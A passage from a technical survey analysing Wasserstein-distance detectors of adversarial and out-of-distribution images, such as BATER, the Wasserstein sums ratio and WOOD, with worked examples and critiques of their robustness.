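(The paper prints the exponent as $-1/2$, but it must be positive, or the score would fall as the residual grew.) The chi-squared score divides each deviation by the variance in its direction, while the Wasserstein score adds up the squared deviations without scaling them. Li and Martínez note that their threshold is as tight as the chi-squared one when the noise is Gaussian. Tightness here refers to the false alarm rate, so the two scores can still miss very different attacks.

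### The appeal of the score

The score can be computed from samples alone, without a density. Caron and colleagues also point out that the Wasserstein distance requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, whereas the chi-squared score is usually used with the assumption that it is Gaussian.

The Wasserstein distance also stays finite away from the data and reflects how far away an input is. Suppose ordinary inputs lie evenly along the segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ in the plane. They have no density in the plane, and as a model matched them more and more closely, its likelihood scores for both $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, 10)$ would grow without limit. The order-2 Wasserstein distances are 0.59 and 10.02, so the farther input looks much more suspicious.

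But the end of the segment, which is an ordinary input, scores 1.15, almost twice the score of $(0, 0.1)$, which is not on the segment. The score works well for inputs far from all the data, but adversarial inputs are usually very close to an ordinary one.

Caron and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein test detects any sufficiently distant distribution, but only as the number of test inputs grows without limit. The proof gives no guarantee for a single input.

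### A small step off the data

A Gaussian with very unequal standard deviations shows what the score misses. Suppose ordinary inputs have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations 10 and 0.1, so they form a long, thin cloud. The total variance is $100 + 0.01 = 100.01$. For a Gaussian, the likelihood score is a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance (also called the chi-squared score), which here equals $(x_1/10)^2 + (x_2/0.1)^2$.

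| Input | Squared order-2 distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, 0)$ | 200.01 | 1 | 2.3 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 101.01 | 100 | 51.8 |
| Average over ordinary inputs | 200.02 | 2 | 2.8 |

The input $(10, 0)$ is one standard deviation from the center along the cloud, which is ordinary. The input $(0, 1)$ is ten standard deviations from the center across the cloud, yet its Wasserstein score is lower than those of about 92% of ordinary inputs. The order-1 score has the same problem, at about 11.7 for $(10, 0)$ and 8.1 for $(0, 1)$.

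If an attacker adds the step $(0, 1)$ to randomly chosen ordinary inputs, the likelihood score separates attacked from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. The AUROC of the order-2 score is about 51%, because the step adds roughly 1 to a squared score that varies by more than 100 between ordinary inputs.

The same thing happens with the two highly correlated pixels from the section on likelihood, where brightening one and darkening the other lowered the log-density far more than brightening both. The pixels' total variance is 5,000 and both steps have length 10, so each step raises the squared order-2 score from 5,000 to 5,100. The score is a sum of separate terms for each pixel, so the correlation between them doesn't affect it.

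How much this matters depends on whether real attacks move inputs in low-variance directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions by ordering the independent ways the data vary, from largest variance to smallest. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use PCA to write the squared Mahalanobis distance as $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the input's deviation along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. In the same notation, the squared order-2 score is $\sum_i (y_i^2 + \lambda_i)$, which doesn't divide by the variance and so doesn't magnify small deviations in low-variance directions.

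Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that attacks detectably change the low-variance components. They divided each deviation by its standard deviation, kept only the last components (from the 2,500th of 3,072 onward for CIFAR-10), and used the variance of these values as the detection score. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 100% against an attack that takes one large step and 92.8% against one that takes many small steps.

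They also made the small-step attack keep this variance close to its usual value, and the attack then failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, the one-step attack pushed the variance more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. This is probably due more to MNIST than to the attack, since pixels near the border are black in almost every digit and any change to them is enormous relative to their normal variation. Kamoi and Kobayashi also note that Carlini and Wagner had found related detectors, including one based on principal components, relatively easy to bypass.

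Later work broadly agrees about the direction of attacks. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) bases a detector on the finding that adversarial noise lies mainly in the least significant components. The detector randomly alters an image along those components and checks whether the classifier's label changes. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also reports that the top components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, but it finds that the middle components contribute most individually. The thin cloud therefore exaggerates a real tendency.

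### What happens when the model is wrong

A score that is sensitive to small deviations is also sensitive to errors in the estimated standard deviations. Suppose the model estimates the smaller standard deviation as 0.05 instead of 0.1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of $(0, 1)$ then rises from 100 to 400, and its likelihood score rises from 51.8 to 201.1. Its squared order-2 Wasserstein score, computed with samples from the wrong model, falls only from 101.01 to 101.0025.

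The error also affects ordinary inputs. If the defender uses the model to calculate a threshold that should flag 5% of ordinary inputs, the likelihood detector flags about 28% of them, while the Wasserstein detector still flags about 5%. The defender can avoid this by setting the threshold on real ordinary data, but the likelihood score will still give too much weight to the direction that the model got wrong.

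Other model errors affect the Wasserstein score much more than likelihood. *Assessing the Quality of Denoising Diffusion Models in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) constructs generated distributions in which a few very distant samples make the mean grow without limit, even as the distributions get closer to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the thin-cloud example, suppose one in a thousand of the generator's samples is a stray point at $(100{,}000, 0)$. For ordinary inputs, the model's density falls by a factor of 0.999, which raises the likelihood score by 0.001. The mean of the samples moves to about $(100, 0)$, so the squared order-2 scores of $(10, 0)$ and $(-10, 0)$, which used to be equal, now differ by about 4,000. Their order-1 scores differ by only 0.02, because the stray sample contributes a thousandth of its distance, and that distance is nearly the same from both inputs.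 Order 1 is safer if the generator sometimes produces stray samples. The effect is limited for images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

### The empty centre of the data

The score can fail even with perfect samples if the ordinary data surround an empty region. Suppose the data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The centre is at distance 1 from every sample, so its order-1 score is 1. The distance from a point on the circle to a sample at angle $\theta$ from it is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which averages $4/\pi$, so the point's score is about 1.27. The centre therefore looks less suspicious than every real data point, although no ordinary input occurs there and an accurate density model would give it a density of practically zero.

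This follows from the convexity of the score. The distance from $x$ to a fixed sample is a convex function of $x$, and an average of convex functions is convex. The score of an input halfway between two others is therefore at most the average of their scores. If a detector accepts two inputs, it also accepts every input on the straight line between them, so the accepted region cannot have a hole or consist of separate pieces.

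The detector therefore accepts every pixel-by-pixel blend of two images that it accepts. Fetaya and colleagues found that a likelihood detector rejected blends of most pairs of handwritten digits but accepted blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. The Wasserstein detector accepts both kinds, no matter how many reference samples the defender collects.

Statisticians have long used depth functions, which rank points from the centre of a distribution outward. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) notes that a depth function can resemble the density only if the distribution has a single peak. Average distance has the same limitation, and a dataset of cats, ships and trucks is unlikely to have only one peak.

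When a distribution has a single peak, likelihood and the Wasserstein distance can rank inputs identically. In an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same standard deviation in every direction, the density falls steadily with distance from the mean, while the order-1 and order-2 Wasserstein scores rise steadily, so all three give the same ranking. Replacing likelihood with a Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't solve the problem that the mean ranks as more normal than samples from the typical set, the distant shell where almost all samples fall. In 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 1, the mean still has a lower order-2 score (55.4) than a typical sample (78.4).

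Photographs show a similar effect. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total variance is about $3072 \times 0.25^2 = 192$. A plain grey image close to the dataset average has an order-2 score of about 13.9, almost the lowest possible, while a typical photograph scores about 19.6.

SVHN's house numbers have nearly the same average brightness as CIFAR-10 images but less contrast, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Their squared order-2 score against CIFAR-10 samples averages about 320, compared with 384 for CIFAR-10 images themselves. So by the pixel-based Wasserstein score, as by likelihood, house numbers look more ordinary on average than the photographs the detector should accept.

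### How far a perturbation can move the score

An attacker's change to an input also limits the change in its score. Let the attacker add $\delta$ to $x$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each sample changes by at most $\|\delta\|$:

$$\big|\,\|x + \delta - y_i\| - \|x - y_i\|\,\big| \le \|\delta\|.$$

The average over the samples therefore also changes by at most $\|\delta\|$. The order-2 score has the same bound before squaring, because $W_2$ also satisfies the triangle inequality.

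A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels per value, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker uses the full amount on all 3,072 values, the length of the perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

The score can rise by 1.74 only if the perturbation points straight away from the samples, and an attacker has no reason to choose that direction. A perturbation at right angles to the line from the mean to the image raises the order-2 score of a typical photograph from 19.60 to about 19.68. Scores vary far more than that among ordinary images, from near 14 for low-contrast images to near 30 for very dark ones. A perturbation with the same maximum change per pixel raised Glow's likelihood score for the frog photograph nearly a hundredfold.

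The bound guarantees that if an input scores more than 1.74 above the threshold, no perturbation within the limit can get it accepted. A likelihood score has no comparable guarantee unless the model's log-density has a known limit on its slope. But the guarantee only covers inputs that were already far from the data, so it doesn't apply when an attacker starts with an ordinary photograph.

In pixel space, the average distance to ordinary images detects small perturbations poorly, and more samples or a better generator will not change that. To detect them, the comparison has to use a different ground cost, different samples or different features.

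### Changing the comparison

Changing the ground cost to another standard distance between images helps little. With the sum of absolute differences that Nwaigwe and colleagues use, the bound for 8/255 per value rises to 96.4, but typical distances between images also rise, to several hundred. The average distance is still a sum of separate terms for each pixel, so it ignores how pixels vary together.

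A cost that takes the variance into account makes a much larger difference. Let the cost of moving mass from $x$ to $y$ be $(x - y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - y)$, which measures each deviation in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. In $d$ dimensions, the same algebra as before gives an average cost of

$$(x - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - m) + d.$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the Wasserstein score ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian likelihood does. In the thin-cloud example, $(10, 0)$ now scores 3 and $(0, 1)$ scores 102. Like the likelihood, the score is now sensitive to errors in the small variances. Much of the difference between the two measures therefore comes from the ground cost, which the defender can choose.

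Another option is to compare the input only with the samples nearest to it. On the circle, the centre is still at distance 1 from its nearest sample, while a real data point has samples right beside it, so the ranking is correct. With a thousand samples from the thin cloud, the nearest one to $(0, 1)$ is about 0.8 away, while a typical ordinary input has one less than 0.1 away. But samples are much sparser in 3,072 dimensions than in two. The bound also still applies, since a perturbation cannot change the distance to the nearest sample by more than its own length.

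If the defender has examples of attacks, a detector can compare the input with those as well. Let $m_b$ be the mean of the ordinary samples and $m_a$ the mean of the attacked ones. Subtracting the squared order-2 distance to the attacked samples from that to the ordinary samples gives

$$\|x - m_b\|^2 - \|x - m_a\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

in which the $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel and leave a linear function of $x$. For the thin cloud and an attack that adds $(0, 1)$, the difference is $2x_2 - 1$. It is close to $-1$ for ordinary inputs and close to $+1$ for attacked ones, so it separates them almost perfectly, where the distance to ordinary samples alone was barely better than chance. But an attacker who adds $(0, -1)$ instead gets a score near $-3$, which looks safer than any ordinary input. As with the likelihood ratio, the gain depends on knowing what the attack looks like.

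**Features.** The detector can also replace the pixels with features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from them. If a layer can stretch a small change by a factor of up to $L$, the bound of 1.74 becomes $1.74L$. A perturbation that fools the classifier must at some point cause a change large enough to alter its output.

*WOOD* (2021) changes both the features and the ground cost. It measures the Wasserstein distance from the classifier's output probabilities to a point mass on each class, using a table of costs for moving probability between classes. The score is the smallest of these distances. Since one side is a point mass, there is again only one transport plan, so the distance to class $k$ is $\sum_j f_j(x) M_{jk}$, where $f_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$ and $M_{jk}$ is the cost of moving from $j$ to $k$.

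If the distance between any two different classes is 1, the score is one minus the highest class probability, a standard measure of a classifier's confidence that can be computed without transport theory. Unequal distances add some information. For example, if the distance from cat to dog is 0.2 and the distance from cat to truck is 1, an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog scores 0.08, while one that is 60% cat and 40% truck scores 0.4. Neither choice of distances helps against an attack that makes the classifier almost certain of a wrong class, because the score is then close to zero.

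Features from inside the network contain more information. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes among its baselines, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a shared covariance, and uses the distance to the nearest class as its score. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared versions of it on 512 features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the outliers:

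| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian for all classes | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian per class | 93.9% |
| The same, components 1 to 9 only | 88.1% |
| The same, components 10 to 512 only | 94.1% |

The Euclidean distance to the mean ranks inputs exactly as the order-2 Wasserstein score does. It works far better on these features than expected from the pixel calculation, in which house numbers looked more ordinary than the photographs. It still trails the Mahalanobis distance with a single Gaussian by 4.6 percentage points. Both distances use the same features and mean, so the gap comes from the ground cost.

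The advantage comes from the low-variance components, as in the thin cloud. The first nine components contain about 70% of the variance and are enough to classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 give only 20.5% accuracy, but on their own they detect the house numbers as well as the full score does. Images altered by a one-step attack also varied more than clean images along these 503 components, so a detector that weights all directions equally loses evidence of attacks too.

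## Comparing a network's internal responses with reference samples

An attack has to change a classifier's internal responses to fool it, so a detector can measure the Wasserstein distance between those responses and the network's responses to training images of the predicted class. If an altered image of a cat gets the label "dog", the detector checks whether the network responded as it normally does to images of dogs.

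### BATER

*Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents BATER, a detector of this kind built on a network with random weights. The network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, rather than the single number an ordinary network stores. It draws a new value for the weight from that Gaussian each time it processes an input, so the same image gives slightly different outputs on every pass.

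BATER works in five steps:

1. The network classifies the input $x$. Call the predicted class $c$.
2. The network processes $x$ several more times, with new random weights each time.
3. For each chosen layer $j$, BATER puts the outputs of all neurons, from all passes, into a single pool of numbers, $h_j(x)$. It has already built a reference pool $h_j^c$ in the same way from a small sample of training images of class $c$.
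4. It computes the order-1 distance between the two pools, $d_j = W_1(h_j(x), h_j^c)$.
5. A logistic regression combines the distances from the chosen layers into one score, $1/(1 + e^{-(b_0 + \sum_j b_j d_j)})$, and a high score raises an alarm.

Here the input is a distribution rather than a point mass, so the score is no longer an average distance to the references. In one dimension, the optimal transport plan pairs the values in sorted order. For example, suppose a layer's outputs are 0, 3, 0 and 1, and the reference outputs are 1, 0, 2 and 1. Sorting gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 1, 2, and the average gap between paired values is 0.5.

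The choice of layers depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, shifted the deeper layers most. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still fools the classifier, showed up more clearly in some early layers. Li and colleagues therefore tested how well each layer's distance alone detected attacked images and kept the layers with the highest AUROC.

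Their argument for random weights starts from an inequality. If the weights vary symmetrically around their means and a first-order approximation holds, the outputs for an image and its altered version are at least as far apart as with the weights fixed at their means. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If its weight were fixed at the mean, 0, it would output 0 for every input. With the random weight, it outputs ±1 for an input of 1 and ±1.5 for an input of 1.5, and these two distributions are 0.5 apart.

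But two ordinary inputs of 1 and 1.5 would be just as far apart. The inequality doesn't show that an attack moves the outputs more than normal variation between images does, so the support for using random weights comes from experiments.

Those experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 143-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the one-step fast gradient sign method, and none was designed to evade the detector. Across 27 combinations of dataset, attack and strength, every AUROC was above 92%, and 24 were above 98%. On MNIST, using four passes worked nearly as well as using more.

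BATER matched or beat four earlier detectors. One of them scores internal responses by likelihood, estimating the density of outputs from the classifier's last hidden layer. BATER's results can't be credited to the Wasserstein distance alone, because BATER also uses several layers and several passes. Li and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence could replace the Wasserstein distance in their method.

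They also ran the same detection scheme on an ordinary network of the same architecture, with a single pass per image. Against PGD, the random network did better than the ordinary one on every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap was largest on the ImageNet subset, where AUROCs for individual classes ranged from 90% to 100% for the random network and from 10% to 85% for the ordinary one. The latter values centred on about 40%, so for a typical class the scheme scored attacked images as slightly less anomalous than real ones.

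Results were much worse when the attacker knew the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier. The AUROC fell to 64.4% on MNIST and 80.1% on CIFAR-10, and the classifier labelled only 20.3% and 11.2% of the attacked images correctly. Results on the ImageNet subset were similar to those on MNIST. Li and colleagues consider these results acceptable, but their attack used only one fixed weighting of the two goals, and an attacker who tried several weightings could do at least as well.

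### What pooling discards

Pooling keeps the values that a layer produces but not which neuron produced them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cat images produce the outputs (5, 0) while dog images produce (0, 5). Both pools contain one 0 and one 5, so the distance between them is zero. Pooling also discards the correlations between neurons. It keeps only information about the general level of activity, such as how many neurons are silent and how strongly the others respond.

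Pooling also dilutes changes in a few neurons. If an attack changes a layer's outputs by $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n$, the distance to the reference pool can change by at most the average of $|\Delta_i|$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, shifting ten outputs by 1 changes the distance by at most about 0.0024, even if those ten neurons almost never vary in ordinary images. A Mahalanobis distance on the same layer could change greatly under such a shift.

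This loss of information helps an attacker. An attacker can evade BATER if the outputs in each chosen layer have about the same overall spread of values as for real dogs, even if individual neurons respond differently.

### The Wasserstein sums ratio

The detector that Nwaigwe and colleagues proposed in 2023 keeps the neurons separate. It describes each input by a graph of the connections that contributed most to the classifier's decision. To find them, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's outputs and works backwards. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes it on to each neuron $i$ that feeds it:

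$$R_{i,k} = R_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}^{-}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^{-}}\right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}^{+}$ and $w_{ik}^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight from $i$ to $k$. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a neuron of relevance 1 that receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 passes back 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which again add up to 1.

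The detector keeps the 1% of connections with the highest relevance and discards the rest. Each neuron then has a degree, the number of kept connections that leave it minus the number that enter it. For the predicted class, the defender has two sets of reference degrees for every neuron $j$: $B^j$ from ordinary images and $A^j$ from attacked images that the classifier wrongly assigned to that class. If the input gives neuron $j$ the degree $z_j$, the score is

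$$\mathrm{WSR} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} W_1(\delta_{z_j}, B^j)}{\sum_{j \in S} W_1(\delta_{z_j}, A^j)}.$$

Each term is the average distance from a point mass to a set of samples. The set $S$ contains neurons whose average degree is lower under attack. One variant requires the average to be lower for every class, and another requires it only for the predicted class.

For example, a single neuron might have degrees 3, 4 and 5 on ordinary images and 0, 1 and 2 on attacked ones. An input with degree 4 is on average 0.67 from the ordinary references and 3 from the attacked ones, so the ratio of the first distance to the second is 0.22. For an input with degree 1, the two distances are swapped and the ratio is 4.5.

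Because the denominator describes attacks, the ratio has the same role as the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But distances behave differently from densities at the extremes. An input with degree −16 is 20 from the ordinary references and 17 from the attacked ones, so its ratio is only 1.18. A threshold of 1.5 would flag the input with degree 1 but miss this much more extreme one. If both sets of degrees followed Gaussians with the same variance, the likelihood ratio would keep rising as the degree fell.

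Nwaigwe and colleagues tested six attacks on five networks. Two small networks classified MNIST digits, and three large ones classified CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the large networks, they built the graph only from the last three layers, to save time. Their main comparison was with random subspace analysis (RSA), which projects a layer's outputs onto random low-dimensional subspaces and checks whether the nearest class average is the same in each. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent, for the second variant of the ratio:

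| Network | Score | One-step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | Ratio | 100 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 99.3 | 100 |
| | RSA | 51.3 | 68.6 | 84.9 | 48.8 | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | Ratio | 97.3 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 100 |
| | RSA | 94.7 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 95.1 |
| VGG-19 | Ratio | 99.9 | 100 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
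| | RSA | 69.1 | 54.3 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 63.8 |

Nwaigwe and colleagues write that both variants outperform RSA, which is roughly true. Across the three datasets, RSA beat the first variant in 11 of 48 comparisons and the second in 4. RSA used the same settings for every network, and its results against DeepFool ranged from 49% to 99%, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The attacks were also fairly strong. On CIFAR-10, PGD could change each value by 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels instead of the usual 8, and the one-step attack could change it by 10%. Attacks that aim for small changes gave the detector fewer useful neurons. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, 776 neurons had a lower degree for every class under PGD, but only 34 did under Carlini–Wagner. The first variant's AUROC fell from almost 100% against PGD to 74.8% against Carlini–Wagner. On one of the small MNIST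 networks, both variants did worse than chance against Carlini–Wagner, with an AUROC of about 40%.

The other baseline, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance around an input's internal responses. In these tests, it labelled only about half of the images correctly, about as well as guessing. Nwaigwe and colleagues compared LID with a logistic regression on the graph's statistics, not with the Wasserstein ratio. That regression used no transport distance and was often excellent. Against AutoAttack on MobileNet, using the degrees alone, it caught 99.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and raised no false alarms. The ratio's success may therefore come more from the relevance graph and the examples of attacks than from the distance.

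### Does a non-differentiable step stop an attacker?

Because the graph keeps only the top 1% of connections, a slight change in a connection's relevance usually has no effect, but occasionally it adds or removes the connection. This abrupt change gives an attacker who follows gradients no useful direction. Nwaigwe and colleagues conclude that an attack adapted to their detector would be very difficult, but they didn't try one.

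The conclusion is doubtful, because an attacker can avoid the abrupt step by choosing a real photograph of a dog and altering the cat image until the classifier's internal outputs match the dog's. The relevances depend only on those outputs and the fixed weights, so the graph, the degrees and the score will match too. For the large networks, the attacker only needs to match the values that enter the last three layers, because those values determine everything in the graph. Matching them is a smooth problem that ordinary gradient methods can work on. Experiments are needed to find out whether an invisible change can bring the values close enough.

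Attackers have other methods that don't need the detector's gradients. The Square attack, one of the six in the test, uses only the model's outputs, and a similar search could use the detector's score. An attacker can also replace the abrupt step with a smooth approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that strong attacks could get past many defences that had seemed to withstand gradient methods.

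BATER poses a similar obstacle, because sorting the outputs isn't differentiable where two values swap places. Li and colleagues assumed that small changes wouldn't change the order, and the resulting gradients were good enough to lower BATER's AUROC to 64.4% on MNIST.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests the idea better with a more recent detector. The detector rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit decides whether it rounds up or down. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector then compares the input's neighbourhood among reference images in the classifier's feature space with its neighbourhood in the space of rounded pixels.

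Distances between the two spaces have no meaning, so the comparison uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distances within one space with distances within the other:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \inf_{\gamma} \int |d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')|^2 \, d\gamma(x,y)\, d\gamma(x',y').$$

As before, $\gamma$ is a transport plan. Suppose each neighbourhood has two equally weighted points, 1 unit apart in the first space and 3 units apart in the second. The best plan matches them one to one. The integral then averages over four ordered pairs. Two of these repeat a point and contribute 0, and the other two contribute $(1-3)^2 = 4$ each, so the squared distance is 2.

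The detector computes this distance for the positions and for the class labels of the neighbours, and also measures how much the label frequencies differ. It takes all three measurements at both a local and a global scale. A support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, uses these six numbers to classify the input as clean or attacked.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was above 95% against 12 of 13 attacks, and 85.7% against blurring. When the attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets. Errors therefore became several times as common, even though the rounding has no useful gradient and part of the key was hidden. The proof behind the title doesn't rule this out, because it only guarantees a gap of at least $\tau$ between clean and attacked inputs, and $\tau$ is zero whenever the bounds for the two groups overlap.

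The same experiments retested the Mahalanobis detector, which scores internal features with a Gaussian likelihood. It reached 91.3% accuracy against PGD, 68.9% against AutoAttack and about 50% against blurring. The baselines did not include BATER or the Wasserstein sums ratio, so their good results still depend on the original tests.

### WOOD: distances between class probabilities

*WOOD* detects out-of-distribution inputs by scoring each input on the distance from its predicted class probabilities to the nearest class label. If the classifier is undecided about an image, the image may belong to none of the known classes.

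Besides equal costs between classes, which reduce the score to an ordinary confidence measure, *WOOD* proposes a cost that depends on the prediction, where moving mass away from class $j$ costs $1 - f_j(x)$. All the mass has to go to a single class, so the total is

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\,(1 - f_j(x)) = 1 - \sum_j f_j(x)^2.$$

This value is 0 when the prediction is certain and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely. It is the same whichever class the mass moves to, so there is no need to search for the nearest class.

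Training makes the larger difference. *WOOD* trains the classifier on ordinary images and on a set of outliers at the same time, with the loss

$$\text{average of } {-\log f_k(x)} \text{ over ordinary images} \;-\; \beta \times \text{average score of the outliers},$$

where $k$ is the correct class and $\beta = 0.1$. The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards undecided predictions on outliers. Each training batch had 50 ordinary images and 10 outliers.

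With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and SVHN's images of house numbers as the outliers, *WOOD* had an AUROC of 99.9% with equal costs and 99.8% with the other cost. The Mahalanobis detector had 93.4%, and ODIN, which sharpens the confidence score of a trained classifier, had 96.2%. At a false positive rate of 5%, *WOOD* with equal costs missed 0.05% of the outliers, compared with 18.7% for Mahalanobis and 15.9% for ODIN.

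The comparison favours *WOOD* because its classifier was trained to give uncertain predictions for outliers, while the other two methods used a classifier trained only for labelling. The comparison also includes no attacked images. An attacker can still make a classifier trained on outliers assign high probability to a wrong class, unless those outliers include such attacks. *WOOD* suggests generating outliers by adversarial methods when real ones are scarce.

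A related method, from *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), averages the network's internal features for each class into a prototype, then finds the plan with the lowest transport cost for moving a group of test inputs onto the prototypes. Each input's score is based on its share of that cost. The method generates artificial outliers by extrapolating from the prototypes, so the defender doesn't have to collect real ones.

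### Detectors trained on known attacks

BATER and the Wasserstein sums ratio both need examples of attacks in advance. BATER measures distances only to ordinary images and uses the attacked ones to choose the layers and fit the logistic regression. The Wasserstein sums ratio uses attacked images in the score itself, because one of its two sums is calculated from them.

| Detector | What it needs besides ordinary images |
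|---|---|
| BATER | Attacked images, to choose layers and weight their distances |
| Wasserstein sums ratio | Attacked images, as references and to choose neurons |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | Attacked images, to train the final classifier |
| *WOOD* | Outliers, to train the network |
| *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Other test inputs, to compute the transport plan |

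A detector trained on one attack may miss others. Li and colleagues tested for this by training BATER on one of three attacks and testing it on the others, and found that it still worked. However, all three attacks use the classifier's gradients and are not designed to evade the detector, so the test covers only a narrow range of attacks. Nwaigwe and colleagues chose their neurons separately for each attack, so their AUROCs measure how well the ratio detects attacks the defender has already seen.

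Some detectors do not use attack examples. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also used a Bayesian network, but was designed to be independent of the type of attack. *KoALA* (2025) compares an image's features with class prototypes using two measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the number of coordinates that differ. If the two measures give different nearest classes, it treats this as a sign of attack. It fine-tunes the network on clean images so that the measures normally agree. An attacker can still evade it by moving the features close enough to the wrong prototype that both measures give that class as the nearest.

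BATER's distances could also be used without attack examples. A defender could set a threshold for each layer from clean images and raise an alarm when any layer's distance exceeds its threshold. But a defender who doesn't know the attack doesn't know which layers to watch, and watching all of them produces more false alarms. With ten layers, each with a false positive rate of 5%, about 40% of clean images would raise an alarm if the layers behaved independently. Lowering the total to 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per layer, which would make an attack that shows up in only one or two layers harder to catch.

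## Scoring an input with a generator or a critic

The Wasserstein distance from one input to a fixed set of samples averages over all the samples, most of which look nothing like the input. A detector can instead search a generative model for the output that best matches the input. It can also replace the samples with a critic, a network with bounded slope trained to separate ordinary data from something else.

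### Reconstruction error as a Wasserstein distance

Let $G$ be a generator that turns a code $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and let $Q$ be any distribution over its outputs. An average distance cannot be smaller than the smallest distance, so

$$W_1(\delta_x, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\|x - Y\| \;\ge\; \min_z \|x - G(z)\|.$$

The Wasserstein distance from $x$ to a distribution $Q$ over the generator's outputs is smallest when $Q$ puts all its mass on the output nearest to $x$. It then equals the distance to that output, usually known as the reconstruction error. The same argument works for order 2. If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 5 and the input is 4, the average distance with equal weights is 2.67, but the reconstruction error is 1.

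If $Q$ can be chosen this freely, the score does not depend on how often the generator produces each output, so an image that appears once in a billion draws counts as no less ordinary than one that appears frequently.

Detectors can search for the nearest output in several ways. Gradient descent can adjust $z$ until $G(z)$ resembles $x$. A second network, called an encoder, can predict a suitable $z$ in one step. A diffusion model can add noise to $x$ and then remove it. None of these methods is certain to find the nearest output, so each gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance. With diffusion the bound may be loose, since denoising doesn't explicitly minimize the distance to the input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that denoised CIFAR-10 images were farther from the clean originals than the attacked images had been.

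Like the distance to the nearest reference sample, reconstruction error solves the problem of the empty centre but responds weakly to small perturbations. A perturbation within the usual limit on CIFAR-10 raises the error by at most 1.74. If a generator reproduces a cat photograph with an error of 3, the altered photograph has an error of at most 4.74, which may be well within the normal range.

A generator that produces only the predicted class can do better. Suppose the classifier labels the altered cat "dog", and the nearest possible dog picture is 8 away from the original photograph. The altered photograph is then at least 6.26 away from every dog picture. If ordinary dog pictures have errors below 6, the detector catches the attack. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version with the same triangle inequality. The proof requires a generator that can produce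 every dog picture and nothing else.

### One generator for each digit

Yi and colleagues trained ten GANs, one on each MNIST digit. If the classifier labels an image 9, the detector takes the generator for 9 and runs up to 2,500 steps of gradient descent to minimise

$$\|x - G_9(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|^2.$$

The score is the mean squared difference between the image and the reconstruction. It is an upper bound on the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance divided by the number of pixels, although the GANs were not trained with a Wasserstein loss.

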